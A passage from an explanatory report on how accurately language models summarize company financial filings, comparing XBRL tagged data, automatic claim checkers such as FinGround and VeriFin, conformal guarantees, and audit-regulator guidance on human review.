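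The study's results support the claim that XBRL removes scale errors, but the model still got about one metric in eleven wrong with tags. XBRL International's *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025) goes further and treats the study as confirmation that structured data is the basis of accurate analysis.

The study more strongly supports the view that models misread figures more often than they invent them. The hallucination rate stayed below 2% whenever the model had data from the filing. Lugo uses "hallucination" to mean made-up facts, not misread numbers that the company had disclosed.

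Reading errors were more frequent for large companies and for those with more business segments, more geographic segments or more complex accounts. This suggests that error rates published for large companies may be too high for small ones. GPT-4 Turbo's earnings forecasts were worse for small companies, but forecasting is a different task from reading.

With text and HTML, the model also made far more mistakes in the notes than in the main statements. With XBRL it made fewer there, and the error rate for the notes fell by about three-quarters. Tags may therefore be most useful for figures deep in a filing.

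The researchers reran the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, and Markelevich told Lugo that it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. One rerun is weak evidence about progress in general.

### Finding the right fact

Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, separated the benefit of the tags themselves from the benefit of finding the right figure. They asked six models 432 questions about 97 filings and supplied the evidence in twelve different ways. An answer counted as correct only if the model also cited the evidence for it. Seven of the twelve results show the pattern:

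| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Passages from a keyword search of the HTML | 47.2% |
| Passages from a search that kept table rows together | 58.8% |
| All the structured facts in the filing | 94.2% |
| Structured facts selected by a search | 82.4% |
| HTML passages and structured facts together | 91.7% |
| Only the necessary figures, as text | 99.5% |
| Only the necessary figures, as XBRL | 99.6% |

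When the models were given the right figures, a plain list of field names and values (99.3%) did about as well as tagged data. Nearly all of XBRL's advantage came from making the figures easy to find and removing the need to reconstruct a table. Software that located figures and rebuilt tables equally well from HTML could in principle match it.

XBRL's supporters can accept this and still recommend tags, because the tags already exist and the HTML searches performed badly. Some failures in the table were visible, since the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions after the keyword search. Keeping table rows together cut that share to 3.4%, but the models then gave a wrong value on 19.4% of the questions even though they had the necessary figures. With all the structured facts, they made this error on 4.0%. All the questions concerned standard items (assets, net income and three common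 ratios), so the results may not extend to unusual ones.

*Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) shows how a model can make mistakes even when the tags are correct. The researchers gave Coca-Cola's XBRL file to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for the return on assets, which is net income divided by total assets. In one attempt, GPT-4o wrote code that searched for contexts named by date, but the file numbered them. In another, it read the file but took net income from context "c-31", which belongs to the statement of shareholders' equity, instead of "c-1", the general context for the year.

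XBRL US's *AI Needs Structure, and Structure Needs AI* (2026) reports a small test by the organization in which Anthropic's Claude compared the margins of the four largest grocery chains over three years, once from XBRL data and once from ordinary documents. The figures were identical, so the test offers no evidence that tags improve accuracy, but Claude used 11,801 tokens with XBRL and 20,912 without it. Without tags, after a few failed attempts to use the long filings, Claude also switched to the companies' unaudited earnings releases, whose figures happened to match.

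### A test by a seller of the remedy

Daloopa sells a financial database that language models can search. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* tested chatbots on 500 questions, each with a single published number as the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 91.6% correctly with Daloopa's tool and 31.4% without it. The most accurate chatbot without the tool was ChatGPT, running GPT-5 Thinking, at 64.2%.

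The gap was wider for the 170 companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, where Claude with the tool scored 88.2% and ChatGPT 42.4%. Period errors are easy to make with these companies because "2022" can refer to two different sets of months. Even with the tool, 11 of Claude's 42 wrong answers involved the wrong period.

Daloopa has published its questions and the chatbots' answers, so others can check them. But several features of the test favor its product. The reference answers Daloopa shows link to its own database, which its tool searches. About half of the chatbots' errors were "ambiguous" cases, in which a chatbot's reading of the question differed from Daloopa's instructions. Rounding also counted as an error, so Grok's answer of 1,459 million for a profit of 1,458.7 million was marked wrong. ChatGPT's score rises to 76.2% with a 1% tolerance.

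Some of the scores that accept answers within 20% of the right figure cannot be percentages of all 500 questions. Daloopa reports such a score of 86.3% for Claude without the tool, but it also counts 159 refusals or non-answers, which would limit the score to 68.2%.

The chatbots also had to find the right document on the web, while a program that summarizes a filing already has it. So although Daloopa's results show that a prepared database helps a chatbot answer isolated questions, they probably overstate the benefit for summaries. They also don't test XBRL, since the questions cover companies around the world and adjusted figures that have no official tags.

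### Eighty kinds of revenue

Björn Fastabend runs the XBRL unit at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and sits on the board of XBRL International. In *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Fastabend (2026) describes loading three years of tagged data from 100 companies into a database and asking a language model which companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024. Fastabend asked five times and got five different answers. Every figure was genuine, but the taxonomy contained 80 revenue concepts and the model had picked among them differently each time.

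Fastabend then added code that chooses a concept for each question, and the answers stopped changing. Fastabend acknowledges that consistent answers are not necessarily right. The code may have removed a useful warning. A user who gets five different answers can tell that something is wrong, but would get no such sign if the program always picked the same unsuitable concept and so gave the same wrong answer.

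The problem is smaller for a summary of one filing, because the program can start from the company's own income statement and use the concept on its revenue line. Comparing companies remains difficult, because two competitors may use different concepts for similar sales. Even the right concept and period may not identify a single fact. In *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, Beskorovainyi (2026) found that some concepts in a contest on auditing XBRL filings had several equally eligible facts for one period.

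### Faulty tags and homemade tags

Companies make mistakes in tagging. *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, from the law firm Cooley, includes wrong concepts, wrong signs and needless custom tags. SEC staff have also issued notices about errors in tagging public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors.

A faulty tag can create a silent error at the source. Suppose Wexcombe tagged its insurance recovery without the instruction to multiply by 1,000. The page would correctly show 96,200 in a table of thousands, but any program that relied on the tag would read $96,200 instead of $96.2 million. Every summary built on the tag would repeat the mistake, so comparing those summaries would not expose it.

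Automatic checks catch some of these faults. As of October 2026, XBRL US had approved 202 checks, including one that flags negative values for items that can never be negative. Such checks work well for impossible values and totals that do not add up, but less well for a plausible but wrong concept. Turner accepts that AI tools will need their own safeguards against wrongly tagged facts. A summarizing program could also compare each tag with the number and heading on the page, but it would then have to read the table, which using tagged data was meant to avoid.

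Companies may also create their own tags, called extensions, for items that the taxonomy does not cover. XBRL International notes that thousands of extensions exist and that companies can tag similar disclosures differently. Wexcombe might create a tag for its insurance recovery. A program that searches only for a fixed list of standard concepts would then retrieve operating income but not the recovery, and the summary would give the 12.0% margin without its qualifier.

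An extension tag still has a period, a unit and a full value, so it protects against scale and period errors as well as a standard tag does. The program can also give the model every line of the income statement instead of relying on a fixed list. These lines will include the recovery if Wexcombe lists it separately, but the model could still leave it out of the summary.

### What has no tag

The SEC's tagging rules for operating companies mainly cover the financial statements and their notes. Most of the narrative in a 10-K, including management's explanation of why Wexcombe's margin fell, has no detailed tags. Earnings calls have none either, nor do adjusted figures such as the 10.0% margin without the recovery, which investors may consider the most important number of the year.

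The tagged statements arrive only with the 10-Q or 10-K, so a broker that wants to send customers a summary within minutes of the earnings release has to work from text.

Models may also need the most help with text. Nandula's small models gave the right figure for 79.2% of questions about the current period in the main statements, but for only 41.4% of questions about numbers in prose.

Supporters of XBRL can reply that a program should use tags where they exist and text for everything else. Du and Tang's results suggest that this is workable, with some loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 91.7% when the models received HTML passages and structured facts together, against 94.2% with the facts alone. The summary would then mix figures from tags with claims that depend on the model's reading. Turner points out that tags let readers trace a number to a specific fact in the filing. A broker could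 therefore link each tagged figure to its source, and readers would know that the adjusted margin and the outlook for next year have no such link.

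## The case for checking every claim by machine

Supporters of automatic checking would test every claim after the model has written it, including the explanations, adjusted margins and forecasts that no tag covers. A checker is a program or model that tests whether the filing supports a claim. Because it compares the written sentence with the filing, it can catch a wrong margin whether the summarizing model misread a table, miscalculated or invented the number.

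The broker expects 40 errors among its 20,000 claims and can let through at most five if it wants 99% of its summaries to be free of errors. A checker would therefore have to find 35, which is a recall of 87.5%. (Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are errors.) *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a recall of 90.2%, above what the broker needs, for a checker designed for financial documents. The checker costs $0.003 per answer, and the answers in the paper's test contain about four claims on average. At the same price per claim, the broker could check a season's summaries for about $15.

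### From summary to verdict

Suppose a summary states that Wexcombe's "revenue rose 9.2% to $4.81 billion, with an operating margin of 12.0%". A typical checker works through six steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims. Here there are three, about revenue, growth and the margin.
2. Classify each claim. Revenue is a reported figure, growth is a comparison and the margin is a calculation.
3. Find the evidence, in this case revenue for both years and this year's operating income.
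4. Choose a test that suits the type of claim.
5. Give a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
6. Repair a faulty claim, remove it or pass it to a person.

Errors in the early steps carry over to the later ones. Luo and colleagues examined 500 claims that their program had extracted from investment memos and found that it had drawn the boundaries correctly in 96% and assigned the right type in 91%. A checker that mistakes the growth rate for a reported figure will look for 9.2% in an income statement that lists only dollar amounts. The search for evidence is even less reliable, and Guo and colleagues estimate that about 13% of claims in their system reach the next step with the wrong evidence.

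A checker needs the verdict "unverifiable" because a filing rarely contradicts an invented claim. If Wexcombe's 10-K contains no forecast of capital spending, nothing in it will conflict with an invented forecast of $310 million. But many sound claims are also hard to verify fully. Luo and colleagues' checker fully verified only 37% to 47% of the claims in the memos, depending on the model, and partly verified another 27% to 42%. A broker that published only fully verified claims would delete more than half of its model's claims.

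### What each kind of test can detect

The simplest test looks for the summary's number in the filing. Its weakest version accepts a match anywhere, so last year's revenue of $4,405.6 million passes as this year's. A stricter version finds the cell in the revenue row and this year's column, scales the value if the table is "in thousands", and compares the result with the claim. It also has to round as the summary did, or it will reject a correct $4.81 billion because the table shows 4,812,300.

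Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured how many errors a check of the numbers alone would miss. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about SEC documents. For each number in the answers, they checked separately whether it matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, item, period, unit and scope. Between 95% and 99% of the numbers matched, but 5% to 15% of all the numbers matched and still described the wrong thing. These made up 68% to 82% of each model's faulty claims. For example, Claude gave Exxon Mobil's current debt as 4,892, which is its long-term debt due within a year, when the correct figure was 4,955. Most of these errors came from reports on investors' shareholdings, which few summaries cover. On ordinary financial statements, 0.7% to 5.4% of the numbers had this fault.

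Growth rates and margins call for recomputation. The checker recognizes the formula, takes the inputs from the filing and calculates:

Growth = (4,812.3 − 4,405.6) ÷ 4,405.6 ≈ 9.2%

Margin = 577.5 ÷ 4,812.3 ≈ 12.0%

A claim that revenue grew 8.5% fails this test. The designer must also decide how much rounding to allow. FinGround accepts any result within 0.5% of its own. If it subtracts Wexcombe's costs from its revenue and gets an operating income of $577.5 million, it would accept anything up to $580.4 million. That includes a false figure of $580.2 million, which would make a missed forecast of $580 million look as if it had been met. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) allows only half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, which is $0.5 million for a figure stated to the nearest million.

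Recomputing a figure achieves little if the inputs are wrong. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial AI agents by their earliest cause. Only two came from faulty arithmetic, signs or accounting relationships, while 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Miscalculation seems more common in longer texts. Wrong growth figures made up 6% to 25% of the memo claims that Luo and colleagues' checker refuted.

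Many claims in prose can't be checked against a table cell or a formula. For these, a checker can use an entailment model, which is usually fairly small and trained to judge whether one text implies another. If Wexcombe gives paper prices as the reason for its lower margin and the summary gives wages, the model may flag the conflict. Guo and colleagues found that general entailment models fail on ratios and margins even when they receive the right passage, because the difficulty is in the calculation.

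A second language model can also act as a judge that reads the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. This works for any kind of claim, but nothing guarantees that the judge has checked the year or the unit. In one test by Hall and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 67 questions about filings. The published percentages imply that ten answers were wrong, and the judge accepted nine of them. The judge in Guan and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to err by rejecting correct answers. On one set of questions it rejected 247 of about 500, though it could not consult the full filings that FinVerify used.

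Repeated sampling doesn't need a source. The checker has the model generate several versions of the text and compares them, assuming that only invented details will vary. This assumption fails for what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. If a model overlooks the words "in thousands" every time, the comparison will find no disagreement.

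Finally, a citation to the source cell helps a person check a claim faster, though the person must still decide whether the claim is correct. Analysts who tried FinGround strongly preferred references to a table, row and column over references to a paragraph, and could verify a figure in seconds. In a test on real filings, 92.1% of FinGround's citations were correct, compared with 68.4% of GPT-4o's.

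The table shows what to expect from each test for three claims about Wexcombe. The third is true but leaves out the insurance recovery.

| Test | "Revenue was $4,405.6 million" (last year's figure) | "Revenue grew 8.5%" (wrong calculation) | "The operating margin was 12.0%" (omitted qualifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Detects it only if the test compares the year | No cell to match | No cell to match |
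| Recomputation | Nothing to calculate | Detects it | Passes it |
| Entailment model | May detect it | Likely to miss it | Passes it |
| Second model as judge | May detect it | May detect it | Passes it unless told to look for omissions |
| Repeated sampling | Detects it if other versions differ | Detects it if other versions differ | Passes it unless other versions mention the recovery |
| Citation to the cell | Reader can see the year | Reader can redo the sum | Reader sees two correct figures |

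### FinGround's results

FinGround combines several of these tests and picks one according to the type of claim:

| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Revenue was $4.81 billion." | Match the figure with a table cell |
| Temporal | "The insurer paid this year." | Compare the dates |
| Entity-attribute | "Wexcombe makes cardboard boxes." | Match names and roles |
| Comparative | "Revenue rose 9.2%." | Repeat the arithmetic |
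| Regulatory | "SEC rules require an annual report." | Look up the rule |
| Computational | "The operating margin was 12.0%." | Rebuild the formula from one of 47 templates |

The verdicts come from a small model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 3,200 examples labeled by GPT-4o. They tested it on 4,847 claims in 1,200 answers to financial questions. The table compares it with three general-purpose checkers and with GPT-4o on the same task.

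| Checker | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated sampling | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| HHEM | Entailment model | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| FActScore | Splits text into claims, treats all types alike | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| FinGround | Test depends on the type of claim | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | Same approach, larger model | 94.1% | 95.9% |

Repeated sampling was the least precise method and the most expensive, at $0.062 per answer. GPT-4o beat FinGround but cost almost 16 times as much. The broker can't assume the same precision, because errors are far rarer in its summaries than in the test, where 19.7% of numerical claims and 28.4% of computational claims were wrong.

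Better search alone could explain some of FinGround's advantage, so the researchers gave other systems the same retrieved passages. With its original search, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers to one set of questions were contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround's search cut this to 11.3%, and the full system, which also checks and repairs answers, cut it to 3.6%. FinGround's rate was 68% to 76% lower than those of the various systems given the same passages.

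Checking removed unsupported claims but did not increase the share of correct answers. With the same passages, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%.

FinGround did worst when the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one, with recall falling to 71.4%. This result comes from only 50 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. At 71.4%, the checker would miss 11 of the broker's 40 errors, more than twice the acceptable number. The false operating income of $587.5 million for Wexcombe, which hides a missed forecast, is within the 5% range because it is 1.7% too high. Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of these small errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that people must verify every numerical claim where small errors can have material consequences.

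The researchers also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at one financial firm submitted 1,847 queries about 43 filings to the system. The analysts reported 27 missed errors, and the paper gives a false negative rate of 3.8%. That rate implies a denominator of about 710, which the paper doesn't identify. It can't be the total number of queries, because 27 out of 1,847 is 1.5%. FinGround's repair stage runs on about 38% of queries, or roughly 702 of the 1,847, so the researchers may have used that number as the denominator.

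A false negative rate is usually the share of all real errors that a checker misses, so neither 1.5% nor 3.8% would then qualify. That share can't be calculated from the pilot because nobody searched for errors that the analysts had overlooked. This may be why the pilot's result looks so much better than the result of the test on labeled answers, in which FinGround missed almost 10% of the errors. Of the 27 reported misses, 15 involved calculated figures whose inputs the search had failed to retrieve.

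FinGround's main test used answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was three to four points lower on answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. If improvements in models remove crude mistakes first, the near misses that FinGround handles worst may make up a larger share of newer models' errors.

### Repairing or removing a faulty claim

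A checker can also rewrite the claims it flags. FinGround searches again if necessary, replaces the faulty span and adds a citation. In a sample of 300 repaired claims, 93.2% were faithful to the source, but 4.1% of the repairs introduced a new error. In one answer, FinGround changed the improvement in a company's operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2. The correct figure was 1.1, so the repair left a smaller error that is harder to detect.

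The risk of a new error grows with the number of repaired claims. New errors appeared in 4.1% of answers with one repaired claim, 7.9% of those with two and 14.3% of those with three or more. Rewriting the whole answer seemed to lower the rate in the last group to 8.6%, but the group was too small to be sure.

New errors from repairs could use up the broker's remaining margin. A checker with 90.2% recall would find 36 of the 40 errors and miss four. Repairing the 36 would add one or two new errors, bringing the total to between five and six, slightly over the limit. That total leaves out correct claims that the checker flags and the repair makes wrong.

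Specific feedback seems to help models correct their errors. Hall and colleagues told models which filed value or formula their rejected answer conflicted with. On questions built from company filings, three models corrected 41% to 57% of their errors at the first attempt, compared with 7% to 26% after a general request to try again. The researchers used different sets of errors for the two conditions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. After three attempts, at least 30% of the errors remained.

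Removing a faulty claim avoids new errors of this kind but can create an omission. Suppose a summary misstates Wexcombe's insurance recovery as $96,200 and the checker deletes the sentence. The 12.0% margin then appears without a qualifier, and every remaining claim passes. The safest option in such cases is to send the claim and the conflicting figures to a person. Analysts in the FinGround pilot valued explanations of this kind more than any other feature.

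### Checkers that may decline to decide

VeriFin and FinVerify send claims to a person more readily because they abstain when they cannot establish the evidence or the formula. In both systems, a language model interprets the question and fixed rules then determine the verdict. VeriFin takes its values from the filing's XBRL tags and the formula from the filing, the question or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer being checked.

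VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, across six models and three sets of questions. But it abstained on 80 of GPT-5.5's 403 answers in one set. In another, with 600 questions, it rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, 37 of which were correct. Some false rejections occurred because VeriFin misread the question, for example by comparing a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026.

FinVerify's results show how much such systems depend on tagged data. With access to tagged facts, it rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers and accepted one. On two sets of questions where it had only a passage and a table, it caught 25 wrong answers in one set and four in the other. Of the answers it accepted in those sets, 89.0% and 92.1% were correct, compared with 83.9% and 90.9% of all answers. Automatic checking is therefore weakest on claims that tags do not cover, which account for much of its appeal.

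Faults in the checker can also look like model errors. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in their scoring program, the share of Claude's numbers that passed the test of meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed.

### Methods that offer a guarantee

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set a cutoff that limits the probability of failure. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to summaries made of sentences copied from the source. A language model first scores every sentence for importance. The researchers then take 100 documents whose important sentences are known. For each document, a program finds the highest cutoff that still keeps 80% of those sentences. It then uses the 20th lowest of the 100 cutoffs for new documents.

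If a new document is like the labeled ones, its own cutoff is equally likely to fall into any of 101 positions among them. The chance that it lies above the chosen cutoff is:

1 − 20/101 ≈ 80.2%

The summary will therefore keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. This holds even if the importance scores are poor, because poor scores lower the cutoff and make the summary longer. On transcripts of earnings calls, the best model could remove only 37% of the sentences, although experts had marked 10% as important. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, averaged the scores from several differently prompted versions of a model. On seven other tasks and datasets, this reduced the retained text by up to about half with the same guarantee, using 150 to 440 labeled examples per task.

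The guarantee covers only extracts. A model that rewrites the selected sentences into smoother prose can drop a qualifier or change a number. When Kuwahara and colleagues had a model rewrite the extracts, fewer summaries met the target than before. The results were still much better than when they simply asked a model to keep the important information. With that approach, only 55% to 70% of summaries met the 80% target.

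A related method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims from an answer until all the remaining ones are supported with a chosen probability. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested it on general-knowledge questions with GPT-6 Luna and a small Llama model. At a target of 95%, only 17% to 60% of the answers kept any claims. The lowest figure came from GPT-6 Luna's answers to one set of 60 questions, where 89% of the answers that kept a claim were fully supported. The method still exceeded its target on that set, at about 98%, because an empty answer counts as fully supported.

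A broker that wanted this guarantee for 99% of its summaries would need at least 99 labeled summaries. With fewer, the formula sets an infinite cutoff and deletes every claim. With exactly 99, the cutoff depends only on the highest-scoring unsupported claim.

Both methods assume exchangeability, which means roughly that new documents come from the same mix as the labeled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when users phrase their questions differently or another model writes the answers. A broker that labeled only summaries of large companies would have no guarantee for small ones, and would need new labels after switching models. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all documents. If banks make up 5% of the broker's summaries, a 95% guarantee could hold overall while every summary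 of a bank contained an error.

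## The case for human review: audit regulators and internal-control guidance

Automatic checkers leave some claims undecided, and someone has to settle them. Supporters of human review also want a qualified person to review every summary and take responsibility for it. Jim Logothetis chairs the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies. He expects AI to strengthen accounting but holds that it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026).

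The case for human review is that a competent person notices errors that a program misses, and that people who must answer for a summary have a reason to get it right because an auditor, unlike a program, can lose a license. Even if reviewers turned out to be bad at noticing rare errors, making them responsible would still give their firm a reason to test the model, limit its use and keep records.

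### Three situations

Whether audit rules apply to a model's output depends on who uses the model and for what.

| Situation | Example | Within the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| A company drafts its report with a model | Wexcombe's staff have a model draft the MD&A and a note to the financial statements | The note is. The auditor reads the MD&A only for conflicts with the statements |
| An auditor reads documents with a model | Wexcombe's auditor has a model summarize the minutes of board meetings | Yes, because the auditor is gathering evidence |
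| An outsider summarizes a published filing | A broker has a model summarize Wexcombe's 10-K for customers | No |

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants. One part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting, and the other covers auditors' use of it. The institute advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI, including indirectly through functions outside accounting.

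The broker's summary belongs to neither part. Wexcombe's auditor gives an opinion on Wexcombe's financial statements and may never see the broker's model-written summary of them, so the broker can't cite the audit as evidence that its summary is right. The broker's duties come from securities regulators instead.

### Reading the rest of the annual report

In the US, the PCAOB standard AS 2710 gives auditors a limited duty toward the parts of an annual report that they do not audit. They must read this "other information" and consider whether it, or the way the company presents it, is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but they do not have to corroborate it. If they find a material inconsistency in the other information and the company refuses to correct it, they inform the audit committee and may change the audit report, withhold it or resign.

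Suppose Wexcombe's model-drafted MD&A reports last year's operating margin, 14.0%, as this year's. The financial statements imply 12.0% for this year, so an auditor who reads the two together should catch the period error. The comparison would probably not reveal an invented forecast of capital spending.

ISA 720, the international standard, is more demanding. It also requires the auditor to compare the other information with what they learned during the audit. Information can be misstated under the standard because it omits something readers need for a proper understanding. An auditor who has examined Wexcombe's insurance recovery would therefore have grounds to object to an MD&A that presents the 12.0% margin without mentioning the recovery.

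If Wexcombe printed a model's summary in its annual report, these duties would cover that summary. They normally do not cover the earnings release, which many models summarize first. ISA 720 excludes preliminary announcements of results.

### Three risks and five kinds of faulty output

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. In March 2026 it published advice for the technical teams that develop AI tools at audit firms. Three risks to audit quality form the framework of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026):

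- **Deficient output:** the tool produces something wrong or incomplete.
- **Misuse of output:** the output is sound, but someone misreads it or uses it for the wrong purpose.
- **Non-compliant methodology:** the firm's procedures permit a use of the tool that falls short of auditing standards, even when the output is sound and staff follow the procedures.

Misuse is easy to overlook because no statement in the output is false. In the FRC's example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarizes the passages it finds. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts and never looks for other obligations that the company should have recorded.

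Methodology can fail when a firm overrates a tool's results. A model can examine all of a company's contracts, where an auditor would test a sample, but its finding about each contract may be less conclusive than an auditor's. The FRC asks firms not to overstate how persuasive the model's results are, though it does not ask for the two procedures to be equally persuasive.

The FRC divides deficient output into five kinds. The Wexcombe examples are additions.

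| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model fabricated the information | A forecast of $310 million in capital spending |
| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is absent | The 12.0% margin without the insurance recovery |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | The recovery described as a regular source of income |
| Faulty reasoning | A conclusion is illogical or lacks support | "The margin fell, so customers must be leaving" |
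| Inconsistency | The output conflicts with itself, or with earlier output for no good reason | Operating income falls in one paragraph and rises in the next |

Reporting last year's margin as this year's does not fit clearly under any item in this list. "Distortion" is probably the nearest, since the figure is genuine rather than fabricated. A firm that tested only for fabricated information would miss such context mismatches, which were the most common error in the study by Cao and colleagues.

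Some deficiencies begin with the instruction. The FRC warns that if a user asks for a summary of a complex document without further guidance, the tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter far more than others. Information can also become distorted as it passes through several steps, as in a summary of summaries, even if each step works as intended.

### Four groups of safeguards

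The FRC sorts the safeguards against deficient output into four groups: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Designers can split a long task into smaller ones, have a second model review the first one's work, and give the model a calculator for arithmetic. They can add fixed rules, such as requiring every statement to cite its source and the numbers to agree with each other. A model that summarizes a lot of complex material needs enough tokens for its answer, or it may oversimplify or drop key facts. The FRC is cautious about fine-tuning because it can make a model worse at tasks outside the new training and undermine reliance on the vendor's tests.

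Certification is an audit firm's own approval of a tool for a particular use. Firms usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so approval depends heavily on testing the model's output. The FRC suggests testing with unusual cases, a wide variety of documents and cases that target known weaknesses. A firm may need to certify the tool again when the vendor updates the model or staff start using the tool for a different purpose.

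Education and governance cover when and how staff may use a tool. A firm can let auditors write their own instructions or make them choose from a tested library. One reason the FRC, the UK regulator, gives for stricter control is that reviewers may not reliably identify deficiencies.

Reviewers need the expertise to recognize a deficient output and the skepticism to look for one. The FRC repeatedly warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It recommends training on the bias and how to avoid it, but gives no figures for its strength. A reviewer may also form an independent view to compare with the tool's. For a summary, this can mean reading the source and confirming that the summary reports the key information accurately.

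### Appropriate confidence

The FRC says firms should obtain "appropriate confidence" in the output, but it does not require a fixed amount of work from each group. What is appropriate depends on how the auditor will use the output. Lighter review may be enough if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. Review may need to be more extensive when auditors write their own instructions, because central testing then reveals less about what the tool will do.

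A firm may accept more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes safer. A model that reads all of a company's contracts and misjudges a few could still expose more problems than an auditor who reads thirty. This argument depends on the auditor's other procedures to limit the damage from those errors, whereas a broker's customers may have only the summary.

The trade-off between testing and review can be written as a simple product:

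Errors that reach readers = errors in the output × share that reviewers miss

The broker can let at most five errors through. If its reviewers find 90% of errors, the model can make up to 50 without the broker exceeding that limit. If they find half, the model can make only ten, which is an error rate of 0.05% instead of the assumed 0.2%. The FRC gives neither this formula nor an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers find. A firm that relaxes its standards for a tool because people will review the output needs that estimate.

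### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC illustrates its advice with two tools at a hypothetical audit firm. One summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings so that the auditor can look for signs of risk. The tool works through these steps:

1. It divides the minutes into numbered segments.
2. A model summarizes each meeting separately.
3. The model goes through all the minutes together for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
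4. It combines the results into a final summary, with a reference to a numbered segment for each part.

The firm's specialists write instructions telling the model to include matters of uncertain relevance but nothing that is not in the minutes. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries, and revises the instructions after early failures. It does not demand perfect accuracy.

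The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. It also asks auditors to look more closely at passages that conflict with what they already know or that affect their assessment of risk. The summary helps auditors focus their reading and may help them notice something they would have missed.

The firm in the example required auditors to read the minutes because it judged this a more efficient way to gain confidence than using a more complex system. Such a system might in theory produce summaries good enough for auditors to skip the minutes, but the firm doubted that current models could do this consistently. If auditors had not had to read the minutes, the firm would have tolerated fewer deficiencies in testing.

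The second tool helps an auditor decide which sales contracts to test. A model extracts terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue, such as bonuses, refunds or unusually long durations, and evaluates those that call for judgment. A program then uses the findings to give each contract a risk score. The auditor tests in detail the sample of contracts that score above a set cutoff. Lowering the cutoff adds contracts to the sample and makes the tool less likely to miss a risky one.

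Here the firm does not require anyone to review each contract's score. The auditor checks that the overall result fits what is already known about the company, decides the cases that the model flags for human review, and watches for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly. Because people change so little of the output, the FRC considers performance in testing a good proxy for performance in use.

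A contract that wrongly receives a low score is a silent error, since it drops out of the sample and nobody examines it. The firm accepts this possibility because auditors test the selected contracts themselves and may carry out other procedures on the same revenue. But the firm then depends on its tests, which may not reveal a rare fault.

The tool for board minutes is closer to what the broker does, but copying its safeguard would take a lot of time. An average MD&A of about 17,000 words takes 68 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. For 500 filings, that is about 567 hours, or fourteen working weeks for one person, not counting the time needed to read the financial statements or check any claims.

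Publishing unreviewed output with a warning costs less than having people review it. The FRC does this with the web version of its own guidance, which an AI tool converted from the original PDF. At the top of the page, the FRC warns that no human has verified the conversion and links to the PDF. But the warning applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell from it which ones are wrong.

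### The PCAOB's general rules

US audit firms work under PCAOB standards. The standards that apply to summaries don't specifically address language models. In July 2024, PCAOB staff published a short report, called a Spotlight, on their conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. At the time, the firms were using the technology mainly for administrative work and research, and they stressed that people remained responsible for the results. The Spotlight describes early practice and creates no new duties.

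On August 20, 2024, the SEC approved PCAOB amendments on the auditor's responsibilities in technology-assisted analysis, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. Such analysis includes using software to search all of a company's transactions for unusual ones. The amendments clarify, for instance, how auditors should investigate items the software flags. They apply to audits of fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025. They may cover an auditor who uses a model to analyze electronic records, but they do not address how to review a summary.

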